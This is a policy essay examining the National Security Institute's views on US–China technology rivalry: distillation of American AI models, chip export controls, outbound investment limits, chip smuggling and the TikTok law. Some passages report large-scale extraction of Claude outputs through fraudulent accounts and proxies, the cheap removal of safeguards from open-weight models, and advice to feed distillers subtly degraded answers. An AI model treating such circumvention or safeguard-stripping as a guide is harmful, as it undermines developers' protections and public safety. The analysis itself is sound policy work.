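# The National Security Institute on US–China technology competition and export controls

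## The institute and its account of China's technology strategy

The National Security Institute (NSI) is a policy centre at George Mason University's Antonin Scalia Law School in Arlington, Virginia. It publishes short papers, holds events and sends experts to testify before Congress. Much of this work concerns technological competition between the United States and the People's Republic of China (PRC), which the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) governs. NSI's authors want Washington to keep American capital and advanced chips out of Chinese hands, partly through export controls, which ban the sale of listed goods, software or know-how to certain buyers or require a licence for it. They also want Americans to rely less on Chinese apps, network equipment and raw materials, and the government to protect the American lead with research money, skilled workers and light regulation. These proposals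 rest on an account of how China became a technological power. Jamil Jaffer, the institute's founder and executive director, set out this account in a July 2023 paper and has since repeated it to Congress.

### People and formats

Jaffer started NSI around 2017. In its report on 2020 and 2021, the National Security Institute (2022) described a small core staff and a larger circle of volunteers who had held senior posts in intelligence, defence, technology and law. Jaffer wrote in the foreword that the institute had given itself the "privilege of focus" and had concentrated on China's rise and on the links between innovation and national security. In 2021 it also deliberately targeted Congress, particularly committees such as foreign affairs, intelligence, homeland security and armed services. It offered members and their aides off-the-record briefings, comments on draft bills, written analysis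 and social events on Capitol Hill. Its written material on semiconductors, for example, covered supply-chain legislation, lower regulatory barriers for chip factories and more federal money for research.

The turn to Congress suited Jaffer, who had spent much of his career there. According to his official National Security Institute biography, *Jamil N. Jaffer*, he worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division and then as an associate counsel in George W. Bush's White House. He was later senior counsel to the House Intelligence Committee and chief counsel to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, both times under Republican chairmen. From 2015 to 2021 he was an executive at IronNet, a cybersecurity company whose co-chief executive was Keith Alexander, a former director of the National Security Agency. He is also a partner in a venture capital firm that invests in security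 technology.

The National Security Institute (NSI) has a Cyber and Tech Center with its own fellows and publications. In 2024 the center set up a programme for George Mason students and young adults elsewhere, described in NSI's *NSI CTC Tech Education, AI & Cybersecurity Hub (TEACH)*. George Mason University reported in June 2024 that Google's philanthropic arm would support a cybersecurity clinic the center was setting up with Howard University. NSI's home page also lists policy papers, opinion pieces, a blog and five podcasts, including *Fault Lines*. HSToday's *The National Security Institute Welcomes New Visiting Fellows* names an autumn 2025 class that includes consultants and executives. The fellows' job is to publish, comment and take part in events.

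### Whose views the texts state

NSI gives policy advice mainly through decision memos, short papers that provide background and then the author's recommendations to policymakers. When the National Security Institute (2023) announced a paper on American investment in China in May 2023, it credited two fellows, Andy Keiser and Michael Geffroy. Two months later the National Security Institute (2023) announced Jaffer's memo on Chinese technology, which lists its proposals under the heading "Author's Views And Recommendations". The recommendations in a memo are therefore its author's, and NSI is the publisher.

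Jaffer (2024), in *National Security Challenges*, his January statement to the Senate Banking Committee, declared that he spoke in a personal capacity and for no organisation. In the next footnote, he said that he had drawn significant portions from the July 2023 memo, some of them verbatim, and had left out the quotation marks. His September statement to a subcommittee of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Cyberspace Under Threat in the Era of Rising Authoritarianism and Global Competition* (Jaffer 2024), has the same disclaimer and reuses both the memo and his earlier testimony. The testimony is formally separate from NSI's work, but much of its text also appears in the paper its founder wrote under NSI's name. This overlap matters more than the disclaimer when weighing the evidence, because the memo and the two statements repeat the same argument and do not independently support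 one another.

### The diagnosis

In *Addressing the National Security Threat of Chinese Technological Innovation*, Jaffer starts from the claim that a rising China will be the defining national security challenge of the next decade or two, and that technological innovation is central to the contest, whether economic, political or social. On this view, whichever country dominates fields such as quantum computing, biotechnology and artificial intelligence will probably win the wider rivalry too. Almost everything NSI's authors recommend depends on this premise, which would make even investment funds and university laboratories matters of national security.

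According to Jaffer, China first set out to dominate the manufacture of technology goods by making them far more cheaply than most other economies could. Over time, he says, it came to rely on stealing American intellectual property on an industrial scale, and it used the proceeds to build an industry of companies that the state owns or influences. He argues that China has now moved past mass production and is innovating on top of what it stole.

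He describes the scale of the theft with a well-known phrase, "the greatest transfer of wealth in modern human history", but gives no figure. Both of his citations for the phrase lead back to Keith Alexander, a former official. One is Alexander's 2017 statement to a House committee, and the other is a 2012 speech in which Senator Carl Levin quoted Alexander. Chinese industrial espionage is well attested, and in 2024 the Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and passing them to two Chinese companies. But Alexander's phrase does not establish what share of China's growth came from theft.

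State planning links the stages. In 2015 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued *Made in China 2025*, a set of industrial plans for moving up the global manufacturing chain, jumping ahead in new technologies and depending less on foreign firms. Jaffer takes his description from the Congressional Research Service, which says China aims to make major breakthroughs and set global standards by 2035, and to lead the world in manufacturing and innovation by 2049. The priorities include telecommunications, high-performance computing, robotics and AI. In his 2024 testimony Jaffer added a 2017 plan to "lead the world in AI by 2030", and pointed out that it came before Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 and well before capable generative AI reached the public in 2022. He also listed access to data as a Chinese aim, since AI needs so much of it.

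On paper these plans are about domestic development. Jaffer reads them as plans for taking in foreign technology as well, and Jaffer's memo lists eight routes by which China gets it:

1. theft of intellectual property
2. forced transfer of technology by companies that enter the Chinese market
3. a requirement that those companies form joint ventures with Chinese ones
4. a requirement that they keep sensitive intellectual property in China
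5. tax incentives to move production and research there
6. purchases of American and allied companies that hold sensitive technology, sometimes out of bankruptcy
7. partnerships with foreign companies, universities and individual academics, some of them through state programmes for recruiting talent
8. membership, and often leadership, of the international bodies that set technical standards

The list covers very different kinds of conduct. Theft is a crime, while joint ventures and forced transfers are conditions that foreign companies accept, willingly or not, in return for Chinese customers. Tax incentives are ordinary industrial policy, and Jaffer recommends them for the United States a few pages later. There is also nothing illicit about sitting on a standards committee. The list is useful for showing legislators the many ways technology moves, but it is weaker support for the claim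 that China built its industry on theft, because most of the methods involve contracts, purchases and policy.

Jaffer's material also contains a second explanation for China's progress, its spending and its supply of researchers, to which he gives less weight. He describes subsidies and cheap loans totaling well over a trillion dollars. China overtook the United States in the number of new doctorates in science and engineering in 2007, he notes, and might be producing nearly twice as many by 2025. A footnote to the memo cites the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which in early 2023 ranked China ahead in 37 of the 44 technologies it was tracking. With that much money and that many researchers, China would have advanced a long way without stealing anything, though perhaps more slowly.

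### Chinese AI at the end of 2026

AI is a good test of the diagnosis because Jaffer stresses it more than any other technology in his testimony, and so much has happened in the field since he wrote. Chinese laboratories now make the best open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) gave a timeline of the important open-weight models. The entries for 2023 are American and French. The last American entry is OpenAI's gpt-oss of August 2025, and all the entries from February to August 2026 come from two Chinese companies, Zhipu (also called Z.AI) and Moonshot AI.

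The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that American businesses adopt Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and close to the frontier in performance, and that the United States has no open-weight competitor at the same price and quality. The committees received documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, infers that the borrowing goes both ways, since prominent American developers build products on Chinese models.

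The most advanced American AI models still lead China's by a matter of months, though how many is disputed. AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* reports that Stanford researchers concluded in 2026 that China had "nearly erased" the American lead. The House committees wrote that the usual assumption of a safe six-month gap no longer holds in critical areas, especially cybersecurity. Their example is a Zhipu model that, according to an American developer in September 2026, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which its American maker had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That gap is close to the usual six months, but the example is alarming because, as the committees also note, anyone can download Zhipu's model and strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

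The last stage of Jaffer's history has held up well. China does innovate, and American companies pay attention to its work and build on it. It is harder to say whether China innovates "on top of" stolen property, and since early 2026 that argument has been mostly about distillation.

### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training an AI model, the "student", on the outputs of a stronger one, the "teacher". AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes one example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models further. Distillation appeals to laboratories short of chips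 because they can obtain a difficult answer once and then use it repeatedly.

The practice is common everywhere and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, restrict the use of their outputs to build competitors. The Americans object to the scale and the concealment. According to Just Security, Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The White House made its own accusation in April.

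The most detailed public charge came on 8 September in a joint cybersecurity advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They described a grey market of "transfer stations" (proxy services that hide where a request comes from) and premium subscriptions shared by whole teams of developers, and said the Chinese government was probably aware. They accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but said it forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy.

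China's embassy in Washington denied the accusations earlier in the year and said, in a statement quoted by TechRadar, that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights". At private talks in Chengdu in July, according to an American official who spoke to Reuters, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft, but promised nothing specific.

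An American official familiar with those talks said Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each side has an interest in having its explanation accepted.

The agencies' case that distillation was "core" is weaker than their case that the campaigns took place. They infer its central role from the campaigns' scale and sophistication, which are measures of effort. A company can put great effort into something that improves its product only a little, and measuring distillation's contribution would require knowing how good the models would have been without it. The agencies also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and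 R1, but V3 appeared in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, while the two American models came out in August and September 2025. Data from them could have gone only into later updates, not into the original releases that startled the American industry. The dates don't refute the whole charge, since the agencies say DeepSeek's campaign began in late 2024 and their list includes older models such as GPT-4o, but the case concerning R1 is weaker than the long list suggests.

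Distillation can in principle transfer selected skills to a smaller and cheaper model. According to AsiaOne, it cannot reproduce everything a leading model does, and it does not remove the need for advanced computing power. A laboratory that stays within months of the frontier needs people who can design and train a large model and run it efficiently. Using another model's answers does not supply those skills, though it does save time and money, as the agencies say.

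*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) offers a more useful division. It separates homegrown capability, which comes from domestic computing power, talent and data, from capability derived from the United States. The latter includes smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers, training environments bought by Chinese companies, developers' daily use of American models, and distillation. The paper singles out distillation because its influence is plausibly large and it looks fixable. On this scheme, much of China's progress can depend on America without being theft, as when a researcher returns home or a company buys a training environment from a willing seller. Jaffer's eight routes also mixed theft with transfers that were not theft.

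On the evidence so far, distillation probably explains a fair part of how quickly Chinese laboratories follow the leaders, but much less of why they can follow at all. That estimate could change as American companies strengthen their defences against distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last as these companies get better at detecting the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The security agencies have advised the companies to give suspected distillers subtly worse answers. If the defences work and the gap between American and Chinese models then widens sharply, the agencies were right that distillation is central to Chinese progress, but if Chinese models keep pace, their makers' own research contributed more than Washington believed.

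Some Chinese researchers also worry about dependence. The Shanghai team warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for someone else's breakthroughs. That would be a serious handicap if Beijing were competing to build the most capable system, but it is not clear that it is. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence and are developing every layer of AI, from chips to applications. Government documents in the Reuters review encourage distillation as a way to get cheap AI into the country's factories, though they don't tell anyone to distil American models. A small model a few months behind the best may be good enough for that purpose.

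## Export controls and limits on investment in China

A Chinese laboratory that distils an American model saves some computing power, but it still needs thousands of advanced chips and investors to pay for them. Washington tries to deny China both, using export controls to block the chips and investment limits to block the money. Investment limits also block the other help that experienced investors bring, such as management advice, contacts and a reputation that attracts other backers. NSI's papers support both tools, but their detailed proposals concern investment.

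### Chip controls since 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the current controls on 7 October 2022, covering advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. A chip fell under the rule if it exceeded thresholds for both computing speed and the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, soon designed two fast models for China, the A800 and H800, that stayed under the data-rate threshold.

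The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. Its stated aim was to keep from China technologies that would help it modernise its military. The main test became "total processing performance", a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on, and chips scoring 4,800 or more were controlled. Since November 2023, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China has needed a licence even for chips it wants to use in another country, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*.

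The controls also cover some goods made abroad, under foreign direct product rules. According to Holland & Knight (2024), these rules apply when a product is of a listed kind and is going to a listed destination, use or user. A chip made in Taiwan with American tools can therefore need an American licence. Some of the listed users are on the Entity List, BIS's register of organisations that need special permission to buy American technology. In December 2024 BIS added 140 entities in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to the list.

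After that, the US both tightened and loosened its controls. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended chip licensing to most of the world in its "AI diffusion rule", but in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In April the Trump administration had required licences for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China, but it relented in the summer. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers.

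The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned that announcement into a rule on 15 January 2026. The bureau had previously presumed that it would refuse such sales, but now considers them case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* names the H200 among the eligible products. The exporter must show that the sales will not cause a shortage for American customers, and an American third party must test the chips. The rule also caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the amount shipped for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to stop banned organisations from using the chips over the internet.

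The next two steps tightened the rules. Quartz (2026) reported that BIS issued guidance on 31 May that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences, as they had since 2023. The diffusion rule had moved part of that requirement elsewhere in the regulations, and it was unclear whether Chinese companies had been buying high-end chips through countries such as Malaysia in the meantime.

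In November BIS turned to computing power that Chinese companies rent. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main changes:

- Exporters need a licence for advanced chips going to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country.
- They also need one for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.
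- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that a chip ordered by an unapproved designer falls outside the controls.

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It came out on the day Trump left to meet Xi Jinping, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026). By the end of 2026, a Chinese company could apply to buy H200s for use in China under a more lenient rule than the one from 2023, but renting the same chips in Malaysia had become harder.

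### What NSI's authors proposed

NSI's papers offer little help to an official choosing between these versions of the policy. In his July 2023 memo, Jaffer welcomes "the imposition of strict controls on semiconductor technology" as one of several steps by Congress and two administrations, and adds that the United States and its allies must protect the technology behind their supply chains. He proposes no performance threshold or licensing standard, so his support for strict controls doesn't settle the 2026 question of whether the H200 was old enough to sell.

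The institute's recommendations on investment were earlier and more specific. *Restricting U.S. Outbound Investment to Targeted Chinese Sectors*, by Geffroy and Keiser, appeared in May 2023, while the Biden administration was preparing an executive order on the subject. Keiser called American investment the "one gaping hole" left after Washington had moved against China's other sources of technology. He and Geffroy wanted the administration to finish the order quickly and to cover any technology that the CCP uses for repression at home or exports for repression elsewhere, as well as the technologies it depends on. According to the National Security Institute, they also urged companies to re-examine both their existing operations in China and their plans.

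The memo also proposed fines for violators and a ban covering the Chinese industries on the White House's list of critical and emerging technologies, according to a trade-press report, *Report Calls for Restriction of US Investments in China* (Bennet, 2023). The list is long, ranging from semiconductors to biotechnology and renewable energy. In *Sarah Bauerle Danzman Statement for the Record*, Bauerle Danzman (2024) gave a federal commission on China narrower advice about a related measure, an existing blacklist of Chinese companies. She was willing to extend the blacklist to more industries but wanted their number "relatively narrow and stable", and suggested starting from a subset of the White House list.

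The repression test is the most distinctive part of the Keiser and Geffroy memo. Most American restrictions are based on a technology's military value, whereas this one is based on how the Chinese state uses the technology. For example, police could use DNA-sequencing equipment to build a register of an ethnic minority, and the test would then bar Americans from investing in its maker, even though the equipment is neither a semiconductor nor an AI system. The test would be difficult to apply because cameras, databases and cloud services also have ordinary uses. An investor would have to find out how Chinese police use a company's products, and might not be able to.

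Jaffer was more cautious before the Senate Banking Committee in January 2024. He argued that investors and companies benefit from the American system and should have incentives to voluntarily avoid investing in adversary nations or transferring technology to them. If this did not work immediately, he said, the government should be slow to use "the regulatory stick" and should try tax and research incentives first. He warned that companies forced to act against their financial interests would comply with the letter of a rule and look for ways around it. Where the government did have to forbid an investment or an export, he said "clear rules of the road" were critical.

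Six months earlier, Jaffer had written in a memo that limits on investment in critical industries "ought to be established by statute" and that Congress should pass such a law. The two positions can be reconciled, because the testimony allows for bans, even statutory ones, in the same industries. But legislation is the main proposal in the memo, while in the testimony it comes after persuasion and incentives. President Biden had signed an executive order in between, which may have made a statute less urgent, but Jaffer did not give that as a reason.

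The earlier position is stronger. A venture fund that stays out of a promising Chinese start-up gives up the whole profit, while the gain to American security is spread across the country, and a less scrupulous fund can take its place. Incentives to invest at home remove the temptation to invest in China only if they are worth more than the Chinese opportunity. A ban at least treats all American funds alike. Jaffer's demand for clarity is sound, but it is hard to reconcile with his colleagues' repression test, which would leave investors uncertain.

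### How much American money was at stake

In the larger of his two sets of figures, from the July 2023 memo, Jaffer puts American direct investment in China at $126.1 billion in 2022, more than $10 billion higher than the year before. That is the accumulated value of everything American companies own there, from car plants to restaurants. Jaffer accepts that some of it may benefit American consumers. He says that a "potentially significant" part strengthens China at America's expense, but does not estimate how much. Bauerle Danzman found that new investment giving the investor an active role had "declined substantially in recent years".

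The other figures, on AI, come from a February 2023 report by Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They counted 167 American investors in 401 deals with Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021. Jaffer quotes a description of this as "nearly a fifth" of all such deals in his testimony, but gives about 17% in his footnote, which is closer to a sixth. The deals raised $40.2 billion, or 37% of all the money Chinese AI companies raised in those years.

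As Jaffer's footnote acknowledges, the last number is the total from all the investors in those deals, and nobody knows how much of it came from Americans. If Americans put up a quarter of the money, they supplied about $10 billion, or 9% of everything the industry raised, and if they put up half, about $20 billion.

The percentages imply about 2,360 deals worth some $109 billion. Deals with an American participant averaged $100 million, and the rest about $35 million. Americans therefore took part in the larger rounds, although a few very large ones could account for much of the difference. This is consistent with Jaffer's argument that American capital, while "perhaps a small relative amount", sends a signal to other investors, but it is equally consistent with Americans joining companies that were already successful. Either way, the figures do not support his stronger claim that limits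 would mean "starving the CCP of its economic lifeblood", because at least 63% of the money came from deals in which no American took part.

### From executive order to statute

President Biden signed the order on 9 August 2023, about three weeks after Jaffer's memo appeared. According to the Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Program*, a final rule came in October 2024 and took effect on 2 January 2025, and a statute followed on 18 December 2025.

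The programme has two tiers. Americans may not make certain investments in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, and they must notify the Treasury of others that carry less risk. Officials do not review individual deals, so investors must work out which tier a deal belongs to. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026), the Treasury targets transactions likely to convey "both capital and intangible benefits". The rule therefore covers buying a stake in a Chinese chip designer, setting up a joint venture with one or building a new plant. It exempts publicly traded shares and contributions of up to $2 million to an investment fund run by others. An American who manages a foreign fund may not direct it into a deal that would be illegal for an American. The Treasury can force the sale of a prohibited investment.

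The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2025 put most of this into law for seven years. Congress added high-performance computing, supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the three original sectors, and extended the rules from China to five more countries, including Russia and Iran. It also authorised sanctions on some Chinese companies. The order had rested on emergency powers, and the act was meant to give the programme its own legal basis, according to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*. The Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to issue new regulations, and the existing ones apply until it does. It published a draft on 22 October 2026 and is taking comments until 7 December.

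Jaffer thus got the statute he had requested about two and a half years earlier. The act names four of the six industries he had listed, leaving out critical minerals and cloud computing. He had also complained that pension funds invest in China, including the Thrift Savings Plan, the retirement plan for federal employees. The exemption for listed shares leaves most such investment unrestricted. Keiser and Geffroy's repression test survives in a weaker form. The order includes surveillance among the dangerous uses of technology, and in the act Congress declares that the president should restrict investments that benefit "surveillance states, and human rights abuses". But that declaration is a statement of purpose, and the binding restrictions still start from a list of technologies.

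### Smuggling and the December 2026 hearing

The Senate Banking Committee's hearing *Protecting America's AI Advantage*, held on 3 December 2026, examined whether export controls were keeping chips out of China in practice. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was the only witness. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reported that Huang told the senators he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He also said that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of misleading investors and the public with earlier statements that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion.

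Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, traces its rise using *New York Times* reporting. In November 2023, three weeks after Washington tightened the rules for Chinese-owned companies abroad, ownership of Megaspeed passed to a newly formed Singaporean entity. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers or experience of running data centres, and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, but it secured a commitment from Alibaba and billions of dollars in financing, and bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. The sellers needed no licence because the buyer was nominally Singaporean.

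Huang said that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look inside some boxes in its data centres. Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. McGuire suggests that one of them may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Chipmakers can supply Aivres without a licence because the controls do not cover sales to Chinese companies inside the United States.

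Investigators have not yet established whether Megaspeed was a front for Chinese owners or whether Nvidia knew. Huang denied knowing of any diversion at the time. His admission that smuggling happens is still strong evidence, because it went against his company's interest. Nobody at the hearing could say how many chips had reached China, which McGuire considers the most important question. Several hundred thousand chips would affect the balance between the two countries, while a few thousand would make little difference.

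The affair supports Jaffer's warning about companies that comply only with the letter of a rule, but gives less support to his preference for voluntary restraint. Nvidia had good reason to know its customers and the means to inspect them, yet Huang conceded that he "did not see clearly enough until recently Nvidia's place in geopolitics". McGuire concludes that the government should not leave enforcement to private companies. The January 2026 rule on the H200 leaves much of it to them, since it relies on Chinese buyers to screen their own customers.

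### Whether denial works

The best evidence that the controls hurt Chinese companies is their effort to get around them. They rent computing power in Malaysia and Thailand, and some buyers pay smugglers for chips. Distillation also appeals to laboratories that are short of chips. There would be little reason to do any of this if Chinese factories could supply enough equally good chips. China also still depends on foreign chipmaking tools. The MATCH Act, one of several bills that McGuire expects Congress to pass by the end of the year, would ban sales to China of a whole class of machines that the Dutch company ASML makes for printing circuits on chips. The ban would be pointless if China had its own equivalent.

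The evidence against this is that Chinese AI is only months behind after four years of controls, but that evidence is weaker than it looks. DeepSeek trained V3, the model behind its breakthrough, on about 2,000 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the original controls. Its success is therefore better evidence about the loose 2022 rule than about the stricter one that followed. Because Chinese laboratories have since used smuggled and rented chips, it is also impossible to tell how they would have fared under controls that kept those chips from them.

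Critics of the controls argue that denial helps China in the long run by giving its chipmakers customers they could not otherwise have won. Demand for home-grown chips predates the controls, since *Made in China 2025* had set out to reduce reliance on foreign firms seven years earlier. But Chinese laboratories would have had little reason to struggle with domestic substitutes if the controls had not stopped them from buying Nvidia's best chips. Beijing has since pushed companies towards domestic chips too. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying one of the Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market. So Washington did not cause all of the lost American sales, but it clearly caused some. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion in early 2025 on H20s and related orders after the American government demanded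 licences for them.

The dispute is about timing. When Washington withholds chips, Chinese laboratories lose computing power at once, while Chinese chipmakers benefit only years later, and only if they can make enough good chips without foreign machines. The lost sales are therefore easier to justify if the next few years of AI development will be decisive. The risk of creating a rival to Nvidia matters more if the contest will last decades. Jaffer's memo looks ahead "over the next decade or two", so he seems to expect a long contest, but he does not discuss this risk.

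Huang's defence to the committee was that Nvidia had argued in its licence applications that the Chinese military was unlikely to depend on American technology. If he is right, the controls do little to slow military modernisation directly, which is their stated purpose, and mainly hold back civilian AI companies whose products the military might later use. That is still a strategic effect, but a broader one than the official aim.

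The controls have probably slowed China, but nobody can measure by how much while the number of diverted chips is unknown. The case for the investment limits is weaker. American business groups told Congress that foreign companies could take any market share that American companies gave up in China. Foreign investors could likewise replace American money, which is why the 2025 act requires the government to press other countries for similar rules. The act also requires reports on enforcement, the first due in June 2027.

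## Chinese apps, network equipment and supply chains

Export controls and investment limits govern what Americans send to China, but NSI's authors also worry about what Americans buy from it. They make much the same argument about phone apps, mobile masts and gallium: if the CCP can give the supplier orders, it can use the product to collect data, sway opinion or threaten to cut off supply. The argument does not depend on showing that Beijing has already used this power, and critics have attacked it for that, most thoroughly in the litigation over TikTok.

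### The divestiture law

The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act became law in April 2024, after votes of 352 to 65 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate. The U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) sets out its terms. From 19 January 2025, no company could distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance, its Chinese owner, sold it through a "qualified divestiture". The president had to determine that the sale ended a foreign adversary's control of the app and ruled out any "operational relationship" with the former owner, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm or an agreement to share data. He could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.

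The act also lets the president designate apps other than TikTok if they have more than a million monthly users, a company under an adversary's control runs them, and he finds a significant threat. The Congressional Research Service's *TikTok and China's Digital Platforms* (2026) lists many Chinese-linked platforms in the American market, including WeChat and the shopping apps Temu and Shein.

### The former officials' case

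TikTok, ByteDance and a group of users challenged the act in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. *Supporters Of TikTok Ban Make Case To DC Circ* (Foretek, 2024) reported that former national security officials were among those who filed amicus briefs (written arguments from people who are not parties to a case) by the deadline of 2 August 2024. The amici in the *ByteDance v. Garland Congressional Amicus Brief* include two former attorneys general, Michael Mukasey and Jeff Sessions, along with Jaffer and Geffroy, the co-author of NSI's investment memo. Former officials filed another brief in the Supreme Court that December. Both briefs represent their signers' views and are not NSI papers, but their reasoning is the same as in Jaffer's testimony.

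The officials began with the data TikTok collects. According to the record before the U.S. Supreme Court, this includes users' precise location, private messages, viewing history and typing rhythm. If a user shares a contact list, TikTok can also read the names, photographs, job titles and notes in it, so it holds information about people who have never opened the app. The government feared that China could use this data to track federal employees, blackmail people and spy on companies.

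The next step in the argument was that Beijing could get the data. Chinese law requires ByteDance to assist state intelligence work and give the government access to private data it holds. The Chinese Communist Party also has influence inside the company. The Congressional Research Service notes that firms in China must have a party committee that can attend board meetings, and that a company backed by China's internet regulator holds 1% of the ByteDance subsidiary that owns TikTok's core technology. The stake carries a board seat. TikTok's chief executive told Congress in 2023 that ByteDance still held at least seven years of American users' data in China.

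The officials' third concern was the algorithm, which ByteDance develops and maintains in China. The algorithm chooses videos for each user separately, so nobody outside the company sees the whole pattern. A small change to it could show millions of people slightly more of one view and less of another, and each person's feed would still look ordinary.

The officials argued that TikTok's proposed safeguards could not remove these dangers and that the First Amendment did not prevent Congress from ordering a sale.

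Jaffer also said in his 2024 testimony that AI makes the app's data more useful to China, because analysts can combine it with files stolen from the American government and companies. The obvious example is the theft, disclosed in 2015, of records on 22.1 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, which held background checks on government employees. A background file from 2015 does not show where a person is today or whom they talk to, but a phone app may. Matching the two for millions of people used to be slow, and AI makes it much faster.

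### The case for a lesser remedy

TikTok's lawyers barely disputed what the app collects. They said China was "unlikely" to force the company to hand the data over, because it had better ways of getting such information. *Brief of National Security Professors Aaronson, Edgar, and Klein as Amicus Curiae* (2024) cited one such method, China's 2015 theft of background checks, in arguing that a ban would not address the government's concerns.

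The theft supports both arguments, because it shows that China has other ways to get this kind of data and that it will go to great lengths to do so. Jaffer's point about combination seems to me the better one, because stolen files go out of date, while an app on 170 million people's phones keeps supplying new information. But his point applies equally to location data sold on the open market. Congress evidently agreed, since the package that contained the TikTok law also barred data brokers from transferring Americans' sensitive data to foreign adversaries.

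The professors' main argument was that a milder remedy already existed. TikTok had spent about 18 months negotiating a security agreement with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, the body of federal agencies that reviews foreign takeovers. The final draft ran to 103 pages, and TikTok said it had spent more than $2 billion, having begun to carry out many of the measures voluntarily. It would have worked as follows:

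- A separate American subsidiary, with vetted staff and an independent board, would control access to American users' data.
- Oracle, an American software company, would host the app and the data in its own cloud and watch what left it.
- Oracle and an outside inspector would check the source code, and Oracle would build the app from it and send it to the app stores.
- Oracle would test the recommendation system for signs that it was promoting videos unrelated to users' behaviour.
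- The government could fine TikTok for breaches, or have the service shut down.

Aaronson and colleagues argue that this would have protected users better than any American social network does. They may well be right, but American networks aren't subject to a foreign intelligence law, so the comparison doesn't address the government's worry.

The government's practical objections were harder to meet. Markey (2026), in *Letter to TikTok USDS*, quotes a Justice Department official who said in the case that TikTok ran on about two billion lines of code, which Oracle estimated would take three years to review. The official added that no review could prove that a feature would serve only "benign commercial ends". Code that promotes cooking videos looks much like code that demotes videos about Xinjiang, and the difference lies in who sets the values and why. The government also said ByteDance had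 refused to stop sending American data to China to train the algorithm.

### The ruling

The appeals court upheld the law in December 2024. It assumed that the law had to pass strict scrutiny, the toughest constitutional test, and accepted both of the government's reasons for it, which were to prevent data collection and covert manipulation of content.

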